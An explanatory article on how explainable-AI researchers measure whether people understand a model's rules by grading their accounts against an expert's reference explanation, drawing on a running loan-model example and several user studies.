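# Measuring whether people can explain a model's rules, with an expert's explanation as the reference

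## What is measured when a person explains a model's rules?

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. Researchers have several ways to test whether an attempt has worked. In one, they ask people to describe a system's rules in ordinary language, then grade each description against one given by someone who knows the system.

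Suppose a bank clerk has worked for a month with a model that approves or refuses loans, and a researcher asks how it decides. The clerk writes that the model refuses people who owe a lot compared with what they earn, and that a recent change of job counts against an applicant. A grader compares this answer with a description already written by an engineer who knows the model. According to the engineer, the model refuses anyone whose debt payments take up more than 40% of monthly income or who missed a payment in the past year, and job history has no effect. The grader marks the clerk's answer partly correct because it gets the debt rule roughly right but omits the threshold and the missed payments, and is wrong about job changes.

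A *model* is a system that turns inputs (an applicant's income, debts and payment record) into an output (approve or refuse). A *rule* is a general statement of which inputs lead to which outputs. Some models, such as a short checklist, contain their rules explicitly, but a large neural network at best behaves as if it followed rules. The clerk's text is the *account*, and the engineer's is the *reference explanation*. The engineer is a *model expert*, who knows how this model works. An experienced loan officer is a *domain expert*, who knows lending but may be wrong about the model. Many experiments need no expert because the researchers built the rule into the task and can use this *known rule* as the reference.

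The clerk's account is based on a *mental model*, which is what the clerk believes about how the system works. Nobody can inspect it directly, so researchers infer it from what people say, draw or do. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually drives the system's outputs. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a seminar of XAI researchers in Germany, suggests testing this by changing a factor that the explanation names and seeing whether the output changes. If the engineer is right, moving an applicant from 39% to 41% should turn an approval into a refusal, and giving the applicant a new job should not change the decision.

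### Four things that share the name "explainability"

The field's vocabulary is inconsistent. At the same seminar, Timo Speith, who reviews evaluation methods, reported finding nearly 250 properties that researchers had proposed for evaluating XAI systems, across 160 publications. Many overlap or have several names. The clerk's case requires distinguishing only four things.

Some writers treat interpretability as a property of the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of concepts in the field, defines interpretability as a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to a human observer, and explainability as an active one, covering whatever a model does to clarify its internal functions. By the first definition, a three-line checklist is interpretable even if no one has read it. But the same survey describes understandability as depending on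 the human as well as the model, and *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) goes further in that direction. An object falling from a table is transparent to anyone watching, but how well they understand it depends on how much physics they know.

Other studies measure the quality of the explanation a system gives. Researchers can judge this without a user present, by checking that the text is clear and precise or by testing whether it is faithful to the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the correctness of an explanation from the user's understanding. Its experiment shows that people can see a correct explanation without being able to name the rule. Two hundred people looked at curves and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in class A or class B. The class depended on whether one stretch of the curve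 held a peak or a valley, and a coloured heatmap marked a stretch as important. The researchers knew the rule because they had generated both the curves and the classifications. In the group whose heatmaps marked the right stretch, 14 of 51 people named the peaks and valleys when asked what the AI used. Another 31 named something else, and 6 named no pattern.

So nearly three quarters of the people given a correct explanation could not state the rule. The exact figure calls for caution, because the heatmap showed people where to look but not what to look for, and they had only 20 practice trials with feedback. An explanation in plain sentences might have worked better. Still, the result shows that a faithful explanation does not prove that anyone has understood the rule.

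Questionnaires usually measure whether people feel they understand a model, which is a poor guide to whether they do. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, warns that perceived understanding and actual comprehension often differ. Psychologists call one form of this gap the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand a complicated mechanism. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found the illusion among users of a system that predicts whether a borrower will default. Our clerk could honestly tick "I understand how the model works" and still be wrong about the jobs.

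A grader who compares a person's account with a reference explanation is measuring demonstrated understanding, which is what the person can show in a form that someone else can check. The researcher still has to say what the person is supposed to understand. Speith separates understanding of the explanation, of the output and of the model. In some of Baer and colleagues' groups, for example, the heatmap partly missed the relevant stretch of curve. A participant there could correctly describe what the heatmap highlighted and still be graded "incorrect", because the standard was the rule behind the classes. That grade is right if the question is whether people understand the model, though it seems harsh on the participant.

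Besides grading people's explanations of a model's rules, researchers have two main ways to measure understanding. Self-ratings ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm". Forward simulation gives people new cases and counts how often they predict the model's output. Literature surveys do not always separate these measures from explanations. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) lists prediction separately, but groups interviews and self-explanations with rating questionnaires under "user understanding of model". Of two studies that report on "understanding", one may therefore have measured what people could explain and the other how well they felt they understood.

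### The chain from explanation to trust

A bank might reasonably object that it cares whether the clerk uses the model well and knows when to overrule it, not what the clerk can write down. The usual answer relies on a diagram in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) that shows where XAI researchers ought to take measurements.

In the diagram, initial instruction gives the user a first mental model of the task and the system. The user then refines this mental model if the explanations are good and the user finds them satisfying. A better mental model leads to better performance with the system and to appropriate trust and reliance, including mistrust where appropriate. For example, a clerk with a good mental model of a loan system would rely on it for ordinary applicants but not for a farmer whose income arrives once a year, if the system handles such applicants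 badly.

Hoffman and colleagues introduce all this with the words "By hypothesis", and every arrow is a separate empirical claim. Explanations might satisfy people without improving their mental models. A good mental model might fail to improve performance, because the clerk is tired or because the bank's procedures leave no room to overrule anything. Hoffman and colleagues also treat it as a primary hypothesis that a measure of performance also measures how good the user's mental model is, and they add that nobody should take this for granted.

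Hoffman and colleagues cite older studies as reasons for this caution. In one, by St-Cyr and Burns, people who drew more adequate diagrams of a system did not predict it better. In another, by Berry and Broadbent, operators ran a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend eliciting mental models by more than one method. They also propose testing whether mental models are related to performance by comparing those of the best and worst performers with an expert's. If better performers have better mental models, later studies can save effort by measuring performance alone.

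*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the journal version published five years later by the same team, presents the diagram as an early conceptual model. It calls the model "deficient for a variety of reasons" as an account of psychology but keeps it as a list of things to measure. Langer, Oster and Speith (2021) make a related complaint about the field, that it often remains unclear how explainability approaches are supposed to deliver what people want from them. The chain may still hold, but these criticisms mean that a grade on the clerk's account is evidence about only one point in it, the mental model. Conclusions about performance or trust require measuring those as well.

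### Concept maps and teach-back

Comparing a learner's description with an expert's is a practice that comes from teaching and is much older than XAI. In concept mapping, which Novak and Gowin set out in a 1984 book, students draw a diagram of the concepts in a subject and label the relations between them. A teacher can then compare the student's map with an expert's or an instructor's to see which links are missing or wrong. "Teach-back" serves the same purpose in words, by having learners explain the material back to the person who taught them. In the 1980s, cognitive psychologists studying people's mental models of physical devices and control systems also needed ways to elicit those models. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, traces much of the research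 on the psychology of explanation to educational psychology.

Hoffman and colleagues applied the method to AI, using a car's cruise control as an example. An expert explains that a control unit reads the car's speed from a magnet on the drive shaft and works the accelerator through an electric motor. Researchers break this explanation into small checkable statements, or propositions, and look for the same ones in the user's explanation. The share of the expert's propositions that they find there suggests how complete the user's mental model is.

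A biology teacher can grade a map of photosynthesis because the science is settled and the task calls for expertise in the subject. A loan officer has that kind of expertise in lending, but a description of sound lending doesn't explain a loan model. A model trained on past decisions may have picked up regularities that no lender would endorse or even think of. The reference explanation must therefore come from an expert on the model, and for a large neural network it is not obvious that anybody fully qualifies. Cruise control was an easy first case because engineers designed its mechanism part by part and can say what each part does.

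### From a grade to a claim about the model

To conclude anything about the loan model from the clerk's grade of "partly correct", a researcher has to assume that the reference is right, that the clerk's explanation expresses what the clerk believes, that the grade captures how well the explanation matches the reference, and that this match is evidence about the model. These assumptions build on one another, but each can fail while the others hold.

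The engineer's reference explanation may be wrong. It might describe the lending policy the bank intended, while the training data taught the model to refuse people from certain postcodes. A clerk who had noticed the postcodes would then lose marks for a correct explanation. A subtler error is to justify the refusal without describing its cause. Peter Clark, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who spoke at the seminar in Germany, defines an explanation as a well-founded argument for why a conclusion is valid, and he notes that such an argument need not reflect what the model did. An argument like this can be good to give a customer, but it fails as a reference explanation. Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by using one rule, instead of a trained model, to set both the true class and the AI's supposed decision. However, their reference is certain only for an artificial task.

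The clerk's words may also misrepresent the clerk's beliefs. Hoffman and colleagues concede that people may be unable to express everything they understand, or to express it well, although they think guided questions help a good deal. A clerk who has a good intuitive grasp of the model but writes poorly will score too low. Another could just as easily score well by repeating sentences from a training leaflet without being able to apply them. Research on learning has also found that people understand something better when they explain it to themselves, so the clerk's account may describe a mental model that the request for an explanation helped to build.

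The grader then has to decide whether "owe a lot compared with what they earn" matches "more than 40% of monthly income". One grader might call that the same rule in everyday words. Another might call it incomplete, since nobody could use it to decide a borderline application. A scale that counts only what the clerk got right will also miss the false belief about jobs, which could be the most damaging part of the explanation.

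Even if all of that goes well, the grade measures how well one person can explain a particular model after learning about it in a particular way. A researcher needs more evidence to treat the grade as a property of the model. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from content moderation. An algorithm that picks out posts allowed under US hate speech law may represent a single, familiar idea to a First Amendment specialist but have no clear unifying idea for everyone else. Their explanations would probably differ even though the algorithm is the same.

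A low grade can also mislead. Popowski and colleagues stress that a mental model need not describe a system's internals to be useful; people manage their refrigerators without knowing the thermodynamic cycle. In their experiment, 1,250 participants tried to predict 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. People did well even on some that ran on large language models, provided that the idea behind the ranking came readily to mind, formed a single concept, and was applied by the algorithm as they understood it. They did badly on some very simple algorithms, such as counts of certain terms, that failed one of these conditions. So the level at which the engineer writes the reference matters. The clerk would fail completely against a reference full of network weights, even if the clerk could tell who will get a loan.

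The clerk's explanation may also include things the clerk knew before using the model. Almost anyone would guess that a loan model refuses people with heavy debts, so someone who had never seen the model might write the first half of the clerk's explanation and get the same credit for it. Baer and colleagues chose meaningless curves so that nobody could draw on knowledge of the subject. With a loan model, the researcher needs another remedy, and the simplest is to ask some people the same question before they have used the model.

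## Whose explanation should be the reference, and how can it be checked?

A grader marked the clerk's account partly correct after comparing it with the engineer's description, but the grade could have been different with another reference. Suppose the grader had instead asked an experienced loan officer how a lender ought to decide. The officer might say that heavy debts and a recent change of job are both bad signs. The clerk would then be correct on both points, even though job changes have no effect on the loan model.

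The reference can come from a known rule, the text of a model simple enough to read, a model expert's description, or the loan officer's view of the task.

### Known rules and readable models

The reference is least open to dispute when the rule is known, as in the curve experiment by Baer and colleagues. *How to Answer Why* (2020) proposes a similar test with a medical theme. A mock-up AI classifies patient profiles by rules that the researcher has set. After several cases, participants state those rules by choosing clauses, such as blood glucose above a certain level or fatigue as a symptom. The researcher then counts the correct elements, the missing elements and the correct relations between elements. The researcher can also build a fault into the mock-up, such as one that too little training data might cause in a real system. But nobody relies on a mock-up, and people's success with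 its rules may not carry over to a model whose rules nobody chose.

Even researchers who specify a model's rule may not know everything that determines its output. Popowski and colleagues graded descriptions of their 25 ranking algorithms from 0 (no real match) to 3 (complete match) against each algorithm's specification. For the "most likes" algorithm, the specification is a complete explanation. Another algorithm ranked posts by writing quality, as rated by the language model GPT-4o. The researchers knew what they had asked GPT-4o to rate, but not necessarily what drove its ratings. Ranking the posts by how free they were of toxic language gave the same order for 85% of the pairs compared, so a participant who wrote "polite posts go to the top" might have noticed a real pattern in the ranking.

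Some trained models can serve as their own reference. A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the computer tries in order, and a decision tree is a branching set of questions that ends in an output. Either one is an exact description of the model because it is the whole model. It can still contain details that a grader should ignore. A tree for the loan model could put the question about missed payments before or after the one about debts, and every applicant would get the same answer. A clerk who gets the order wrong can therefore still understand who gets a loan. Length is a bigger problem, because a person can hardly state a hundred rules, even if each one is easy to read.

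### Why a domain expert's rules are a different standard

Domain experts are an appealing source because they can often explain their reasoning at length, but a case from education gives an idea of how much such an explanation can miss. Education researchers say that students are "gaming the system" when they exploit tutoring software instead of learning, for example by guessing or by asking for hints until the software gives the answer. In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, Pinto and Paquette (2025) describe an earlier attempt by Paquette and two other researchers to write down how an expert recognises this behaviour. The expert reasoned aloud through records of students' actions. The researchers turned this reasoning into yes/no features and then, with further input from the expert, into 13 explicit patterns. In one pattern,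 a student asks for help while looking for the final hint, gives a wrong answer, and then gives a similar wrong answer.

The records came from 59 students who used an algebra tutor for a school year. An expert had already labelled 10,397 short sequences of actions, 708 of them as gaming. The 13 patterns agreed with these labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.430 on the training data and 0.330 on unseen data, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the unseen data, the patterns flagged just over half of the sequences the expert had labelled as gaming, but about seven in ten of the sequences they flagged did not have that label.

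These figures compare stated rules with human labels, not with an AI system's outputs. Rules drawn from an expert's reasoning, and refined with the expert's help, only partly reproduced expert judgments. This doesn't show that the expert was wrong about gaming. The expert may have recognised signs that never came up in the interviews, the yes/no features may have lost some of what the expert said, and the labels may be inconsistent. The patterns still did better than an earlier machine-learning model, which scored 0.218 on unseen data. An expert's careful statement of a rule therefore needs testing on cases if it is to serve as a reference, and the fall from 0.430 to 0.330 is a reason to test it on new ones. An expert on a model has an advantage here, because they can run the model on as many test questions as they like.

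Pinto and Paquette then trained a neural network on the same task and designed it to learn patterns in the same form as the expert's. Each learned pattern is a grid showing which features must be present in each of three consecutive actions, and the network flags a sequence only if at least one pattern fits it exactly. The final network had 132 patterns and reached a kappa of 0.319 on the unseen data, almost matching the kappa of the expert's 13 patterns.

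None of the 132 learned patterns exactly matched one of the expert's. Turning a learned pattern into an expert one would mean changing 13.5 cells of the grid on average. About seven of those changes come from length, since the learned patterns required 12.0 features on average and the expert's three-action patterns required 4.9. The comparison is a little rough because the researchers had to trim expert patterns that covered four actions and pad those that covered two. Only three pairs were close, differing in three to five cells.

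A teacher might study this network for a month and learn to describe its patterns accurately, yet a grader using the expert's 13 patterns as the reference would find almost no matches. Another teacher, who had never seen the network but knew a lot about how students cheat tutoring software, could get nearly full marks. The grade would measure agreement with accepted practice, which is no evidence that anybody understands the model. That agreement can still be worth measuring, for instance to find out whether staff know a guideline, and comparing accepted practice with the model can show where they differ. The model's accuracy doesn't justify using the domain expert's explanation as the reference either, because the network matched the labels about as well as the expert's patterns did while using different rules.

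A grader would need a summary of the network's patterns, written by somebody who knows the network. The patterns themselves would be a perfectly faithful reference, but no user would recite all 132 of them, with a dozen features each.

### When technical people write the reference

For most models in use, then, the reference has to come from a model expert. Developers are the obvious candidates, and there is some evidence on how they explain models to people outside their field. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) asked students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning to explain a screening tool for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that diabetes can cause. Most of the students had worked as software engineers or data scientists, including as interns. The tool uses an image of the eye and the patient's age and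 gender to rate the disease from 0 to 4. Each student spent about eight hours writing two explanations, one of the tool in general and one of a single diagnosis.

In the first experiment, 124 participants received different versions of a policy on how to explain AI systems. The researchers judged almost all of their explanations, both the general ones for nurses and the individual ones for patients, likely to be too hard for those readers to understand. The most common fault, in 88% of the solutions, was that readers would need to know machine learning. Almost half of the individual explanations highlighted parts of the image without saying what the highlighting meant. One participant printed a string of numbers for the top row of pixels. In a second experiment, 70 more participants knew that their course grade depended on following the policy, but their explanations were little clearer.

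No nurses or patients took part in the judging. The researchers had interviewed medical professionals and patients beforehand, but they concede they may be harsher critics than the average user. The participants also hadn't built the model themselves, so they knew it less well than its builder would. And unlike a patient leaflet, a reference only needs to be clear to the grader.

Even so, the experiment suggests that an expert's reference may cover the wrong topics. Left to themselves, many participants wrote about what developers look at, such as the distribution of the training data or tables of right and wrong predictions. If a reference consists of such statements, a nurse who can correctly say what raises the tool's rating will still miss most of them, and the low grade will reflect the developer's choice of topics. It would help to ask the expert which inputs lead to which outputs,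 in words a user might choose, and to have someone from the user group restate the draft before the expert approves it. The draft also needs a check for mistakes, because in the first experiment 7% of the individual explanations and 12% of the general ones were technically wrong or unintelligible even to specialists.

A design method by Eiband and colleagues offers a more systematic way to find the right level. As Chazette, Klünder and colleagues (2022) summarise it in *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?*, designers first set out an expert mental model containing the key components of the algorithm. They then find out how users see the system and compare the two views to form a target mental model, which keeps the components that both experts and users consider relevant and useful. Tsai and Brusilovsky followed these steps for a system that recommends people to one another, with 14 participants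 for the user stage and 15 for the target. They aimed to design better interfaces, but a target mental model could also serve as a reference. However, if designers drop whatever users find uninteresting, possibly starting with the missed-payment rule, high grades become too easy to get.

### Studies that used experts' explanations as the key

In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024), the person who created the AI decided what counted as understanding it. The 69 participants watched the AI play a version of tic-tac-toe on a board of 36 squares, where four in a row wins. A neural network estimated the chances of a win, a loss and a draw for each square, and the AI chose its moves based on the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss. Participants answered questions during the games and described the AI's method at the end.

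The researchers drew up a list of 35 concepts from these answers and revised it with the creator's help. The creator picked ten of them for the scoring key and gave each a weight or a range of weights. Participants earned between 11 and 15 points for noticing that the AI does not consider its opponent's moves, but only 2 for saying that it picks squares with high scores. They lost 15 for saying that it learns. Because some weights were ranges, the researchers tried four combinations of weights. Nine of the ten best participants under one combination were also in the top ten under the other three, and the bottom ten were the same people every time.

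That is reassuring about the exact weights, but all four combinations stayed within the limits that one person had set, and another expert might have picked different concepts. The list also began with what participants had said, so a fact about the AI that none of them noticed was unlikely to get into the key. The creator's knowledge was plainly needed on one point. Participants earned points both for saying that the AI picks high-scoring squares and for saying that it doesn't, presumably because each was true of some moves. A grader without the creator's help would have taken one of these answers for a mistake.

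Beierling, Richter and colleagues (2023), in *What you need to know about a learning robot*, used many experts instead of one. They studied an algorithm that lets a robot arm improve its movements from people's ratings. They asked more than 60 scientists who had worked on the algorithm or on related ones to explain it to laypeople. Nineteen replied, nine with complete and usable answers. Lay readers could not follow the raw texts, so the researchers condensed them by merging words that meant the same thing, dropping every concept that had fewer than three mentions or came from only one expert, and arranging the rest in a concept map.

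Ten people without a technical background trained the arm to play miniature golf by liking or not liking its strokes, then commented on a video of the session. The researchers processed these accounts the same way as the experts' texts and sorted the concepts into known, misunderstood, missing and irrelevant. For example, the participants knew that the robot received ratings, but not that the algorithm treated them as a reward to learn from.

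Requiring two experts to mention each concept makes it less likely that one person's mistake ends up in the reference. But it also removes correct details that only one expert mentioned, and it measures agreement among experts rather than truth. The "irrelevant" category is also questionable. Much of what participants said about the ball, the goal and the speed of the stroke was put there because the experts had explained the algorithm apart from any task. An accurate description of how the arm's strokes changed answers a different question, which may be the one that matters to someone who has to train the robot.

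Hoffman and colleagues describe a lighter procedure called ShadowBox Lite. The user reads a proposed explanation, such as one of how cruise control works, and lists what is good and bad about it. Researchers then compare this list with an expert's. This avoids a long interview, but Hoffman and colleagues warn that it may not reveal the user's whole mental model.

### Several right answers

All of these procedures produce a single answer key, but a model can have more than one correct description. The engineer's rule is to refuse anyone with debt payments above 40% of income or a missed payment in the past year. A colleague might write that the model approves people who have paid on time for a year and have at least 60% of their income left after debt payments. The two rules give the same decision for every applicant, but a grader who checks the colleague's answer for a refusal and the figure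 40% could easily mark it down. A third person might write that the model turns away people who are overstretched or have recently fallen behind. This is also true but vaguer, and whether it deserves full marks depends on how much detail the question asked for.

A harder case is two rules that differ in meaning but give the same results on the cases people have seen. Popowski and colleagues found that ranking by replies, retweets or views would have put every pair of posts they compared in the same order as ranking by likes, the rule one algorithm used. Many participants named one of these other counts and predicted very well. "Most replies" is a false description of what the algorithm counts, and a post with many likes and no replies would expose the error. But participants could not have learned this from the posts they saw, so a grade of "incorrect" here reflects the choice of posts more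 than the participants.

However, a rule should not count as correct just because it happened to work. Two participants whose algorithm ranked posts by first-person pronouns made almost perfect predictions by ranking posts lower if they were 15, 16 or 17 days old. This worked only because of a coincidence in the sample, and the rule would fail on next month's posts.

### Checks before grading

The first check is whether someone can use the reference to predict the model's outputs on cases that its writer did not use. Someone who hasn't seen the outputs applies the engineer's text to, say, 300 loan applications, and the researcher counts how often the results match the model's decisions. This will quickly show if the text is too vague to apply. The match rate needs a baseline. In the gaming data, gaming was so rare that a rule that never flagged anyone would have agreed with the expert on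 93% of the sequences. The cases should also include some where the reference and rival explanations predict different outputs, such as applicants with low debts from the postcodes that the model might have learned to refuse, or posts with many likes and few replies. If the reference fails, the expert can revise it, but the revised text has to be tested on new cases. If the best available reference matches the model 85% of the time, even an account that agrees with it completely will be wrong about roughly one case in seven, so the researcher should report the match rate next to the grades.

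Next, a second expert on the model should write an explanation without seeing the first. Two experts who have read the same design document may repeat the same error, so at least one of them should ideally base their explanation on the model's behaviour.

The researcher then grades one expert's text against the other's, as if a participant had written it. The score is a practical ceiling for participants. Suppose the first engineer's reference contains ten propositions and the second engineer's text contains six of them and nothing else. The second engineer scores 60%, so a clerk who also scores 60% has done as well as an expert. Grading in the other direction gives the first engineer 100%, since the longer text contains all six of the second engineer's propositions. A gap like this suggests that the two texts differ in detail rather than substance. If both scores are low, the experts either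 disagree about the model or have written about different aspects of it, and they need to settle which before anyone grades a participant. Beierling and colleagues collected nine texts, which would have been enough for this comparison, but combined them into a single map. The key in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* rested on one creator's judgment.

The last step is to list the acceptable alternatives before grading begins. A grader who decides case by case will tend to favor answers that are well written or worded like the reference. Good sources of alternatives are the second expert's text and a few trial accounts from people who will not take part in the study. Each alternative should be put through the same test on held-out cases as the reference. The colleague's version of the loan rule would pass, since it always gives the same answer. "Most replies" would pass on ordinary posts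 but fail on posts chosen to separate replies from likes. The researcher therefore has to decide in advance whether participants must explain what the algorithm counts or only what it will do with the posts people normally see.

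## How are people's accounts collected and graded?

With a reference and a list of acceptable alternatives ready, the researcher can find out what people believe about the model. Suppose the bank has meanwhile updated its loan model, so that job history now matters. The engineer's new reference has four propositions:

1. Debt payments above 40% of monthly income mean refusal.
2. Five years in one job override the debt rule.
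3. A missed payment in the past year always means refusal.
4. Income level alone plays no part.

A clerk who knows all four rules may still leave some out, and how many the clerk writes down depends a good deal on how the researcher asks.

### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask people an open question after they have used or watched the system. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, had 124 people watch an AI make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, then asked them to describe the steps in its approach or method. An open question like this gives no hints about the answer, but it is hard to interpret what people leave out. A clerk who doesn't mention income may know that it plays no part or may never have thought about it. Some participants in the ranking experiment by Popowski and colleagues mentioned features they had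 ruled out, such as dates and likes, but researchers can't rely on people to do this.

An open question also needs a single, stable subject. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* asked almost the same question of people who had watched three games of the tic-tac-toe variant. It discarded the answers because the AI's noise level had been different in the second game, so participants might have been describing two different AIs. The scores came instead from questions participants answered during and between the games.

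Cued questions are about particular parts of the system. Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking them just after the task, and suggest asking for the system's major components or steps, or for situations in which it might make bad decisions. For the second proposition, the researcher could ask the clerk, "When does the model approve someone with heavy debts?" But this wording reveals that the model sometimes does so, and a clerk who had never noticed might now guess at a reason. The tic-tac-toe researchers asked after every move whether there was a flaw in the AI's reasoning, which could also have prompted people to look for one. It is sensible to ask the open question first, then the cued ones, and to grade the two sets of answers separately. The difference between the grades partly indicates how much people know but don't volunteer, though some of it will come from the hints.

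In teach-back, the person listening to the clerk's explanation can ask what "heavy debts" means. This can clear up vague wording, and it shows how the clerk connects the rules. The main risk is that people repeat phrases they have been taught. Some of Anderson and colleagues' participants saw "reward bars", which showed how many points the AI predicted from each kind of event. The tutorial described these bars as the AI's prediction of the score it would receive in the future. Of the 13 people who later wrote that the AI looked ahead, nine had seen the bars. Those nine may have understood the AI better than the others, or just repeated the tutorial's wording.

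A diagram makes it harder to be vague about how factors connect. The clerk would have to draw an arrow from "five years in one job" to the debt rule and decide whether to draw another to the missed-payment rule. *How to Answer Why* points out that a mental model can lack a relevant element, contain an irrelevant one or relate the right elements wrongly. A list of factors can reveal only the first two faults, while a diagram can also reveal the third. However, diagrams take time to draw, and people who rarely draw them may leave out conditions they would have put in a sentence.

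*How to Answer Why* proposes having people pick rules from menus. This requires hardly any writing, but the options give people hints. The menus also miss any belief that the researcher didn't anticipate, such as a clerk's suspicion that the model is stricter on Fridays.

When people criticise an explanation, as in ShadowBox Lite, some of their comments may be about the writing rather than the system. In the cruise control example, a user agrees that the unit has to know how fast the car is going, but doubts that it detects the engine speed and complains that the text is too technical. A grader interested in the user's mental model should set aside the complaint about the text. Users see the expert's critique afterwards, so the same text will not work as a test again.

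The researcher could also plant a mistake in the text, as in Hoffman and colleagues' "glitch detector task". If the clerk objects to a statement that the loan model favours high earners, this shows knowledge of the fourth proposition that an open question might well have missed. But recognising a mistake is easier than stating a rule, and a clerk who misses the mistake may simply have read carelessly.

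All these methods can be used at the end of a study or throughout it. *Micro-entries* (Block and Ragan, 2020) proposes repeatedly asking people to describe the patterns they notice while they use a system. The researcher can then see when a belief appeared and what replaced it. Block and Ragan count the extra reflection as an advantage, but it also makes participants less like ordinary users, who aren't interrupted with questions.

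Even a single request can have this effect. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) reports a study of people who built software with AI tools, including the coding assistant Claude Code. Seven participants voiced doubts about their design when they had to describe it, and some had not reflected on it until the survey after the task.

Most of these methods produce text or speech that someone has to analyse, which is slow. Hoffman and colleagues say that not every participant needs to go through them and that a representative group of 10 to 12 may be enough. That should be enough to find the common misunderstandings, but it is too few to reliably compare, say, two ways of training clerks.

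### Writing skill and effort

Follow-up questions or spoken answers help clerks who know more than they can put in writing. A researcher can also ask everyone to explain something familiar and unrelated to the model, such as how a ticket machine works. If the people who explain the ticket machine badly also get low grades for explaining the loan model, writing skill is probably part of the reason.

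Popowski and colleagues paid participants $5, plus 10 cents for each correct prediction beyond the first 15, out of 30 in total. They paid nothing extra for a fuller description, so some short answers may reflect low effort rather than poor understanding.

Researchers often remove answers that look careless, but length is a poor test of care. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which 30 people explained the behaviour of AI players in the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers excluded explanations that were gibberish or had fewer than three words, and dropped six participants as a result. That may have been reasonable for StarCraft, where two words can hardly describe a strategy. In the ranking experiment, however, the two words "most likes" completely and correctly described one of the algorithms.

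### One grade for the whole answer

Three people now explain the updated loan model:

- Person A writes that high debt or a recent missed payment means refusal.
- Person B gives all four propositions and adds that the model refuses applicants over 60, which is false.
- Person C writes that high earners are approved.

A whole-answer scale gives each account a single grade, such as incorrect, partly correct or correct. On this scale, A is partly correct and C is incorrect. B's grade depends on what "correct" means. If an account only has to contain everything in the reference, B is correct. If it must also contain nothing false, B is only partly correct and gets the same grade as A, who knows half as much. The instructions to graders should define "correct" before grading begins.

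C may have based this answer on seeing many high earners approved. The model compares debt payments with income, so people who earn a lot are more likely to stay under the 40% limit. The answer is still wrong about the rule, because the model will refuse a high earner who missed a payment last spring. If graders gave credit for noticing the pattern, they would be testing whether people know whom the model usually approves rather than how it decides.

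More grading levels allow finer distinctions. On Popowski and colleagues' scale from 0 to 3, the middle grades are a weak match (1) and a strong match (2), so A might get a 1 and B a 2. But the grader still has to decide how much can be missing before a strong match becomes a weak one.

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, categorized people's answers by type. The answers were about rules for checking whether hiring decisions are fair, such as one that requires men and women to receive job offers in proportion to their numbers among the applicants. Participants had read the rules, so the surveys tested whether people understood a rule after an explanation, not whether they could work it out by watching a model.

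Participants answered nine comprehension questions with the rule in view. For example, if a manager makes offers to 10 of 100 male applicants, how many of 200 female applicants must get one? (The answer is 20.) The survey then removed the rule from view and asked people to explain it in their own words. The researchers sorted the explanations into five codes:

- *Correct*: describes the rule correctly.
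- *Partially correct*: has some errors or is somewhat vague.
- *Neither*: vaguely describes the rule's purpose instead of how it works, or only gives an opinion.
- *Incorrect*: is wrong or irrelevant.
- *None*: gives no answer or expresses confusion.

"It makes sure that hiring is fair" would be graded *neither*. The statement is true, but someone who believed it could still not know how many offers the women should get. Such an answer doesn't fit well anywhere on a three-level scale.

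Study 1, in August 2019, included 147 people in the United States. Those with *correct* explanations averaged 7.71 out of 9 on the comprehension questions, compared with 7.03 for *partially correct*, 5.13 for *neither* and 4.24 for *incorrect*. Two of the questions had four options and seven had two, so random guessing would earn 4 points on average, and people with *incorrect* explanations did hardly better than that. The grades and the test scores agree quite well here, but a single researcher graded the explanations, and people wrote them after answering nine questions that may have taught them something about the rule.

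Some wrong answers in Study 1 came from people who hadn't stuck to the rule. In pilot interviews, Saha and colleagues had noticed participants answering from their own ideas of fairness, so they added a question about this. The 89 people who said they had applied only the given rule averaged 7.09, compared with 4.90 for those who said they had used their own ideas instead and 4.68 for those who said they had mixed the two. People who departed from the rule were also worse at explaining it and no more likely to object to it, so Saha and colleagues conclude that they had not understood it. A clerk could likewise describe how the bank ought to lend, so it is worth asking people whether they have described the model or their own view.

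In Study 2, conducted in early 2020, 349 people each saw one of four rules. The first rule again required equal shares of male and female candidates to get offers. The second required equal shares of *qualified* men and women to be turned down, and the third required equal shares of *unqualified* men and women to get offers. The fourth combined the second and third. This time two or three researchers coded each explanation and settled their disagreements.

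The comprehension questions worked less well in this study. For each rule, the researchers dropped the questions that didn't fit with the rest, leaving four to eight, and expressed each score as a share of the maximum. The average scores were 0.83 for people whose explanations were coded *correct*, 0.58 for *partially correct*, 0.44 for *neither*, 0.52 for *incorrect* and 0.48 for *none*. Guessing would earn roughly 0.4, so only people with fully correct explanations scored far above it. The order had also changed, with *incorrect* now above *neither*, so the five codes don't form an ordered scale. Perhaps people who get a mechanism wrong score higher because they have at least tried to work one out.

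In Study 2, people with at least a bachelor's degree scored 0.14 higher than people who hadn't finished high school, after adjusting for which rule they saw. These scores came from questions with fixed options, so writing skill can't fully explain the gap, though reading skill may explain part of it. Grading written explanations could put less educated people at a further disadvantage.

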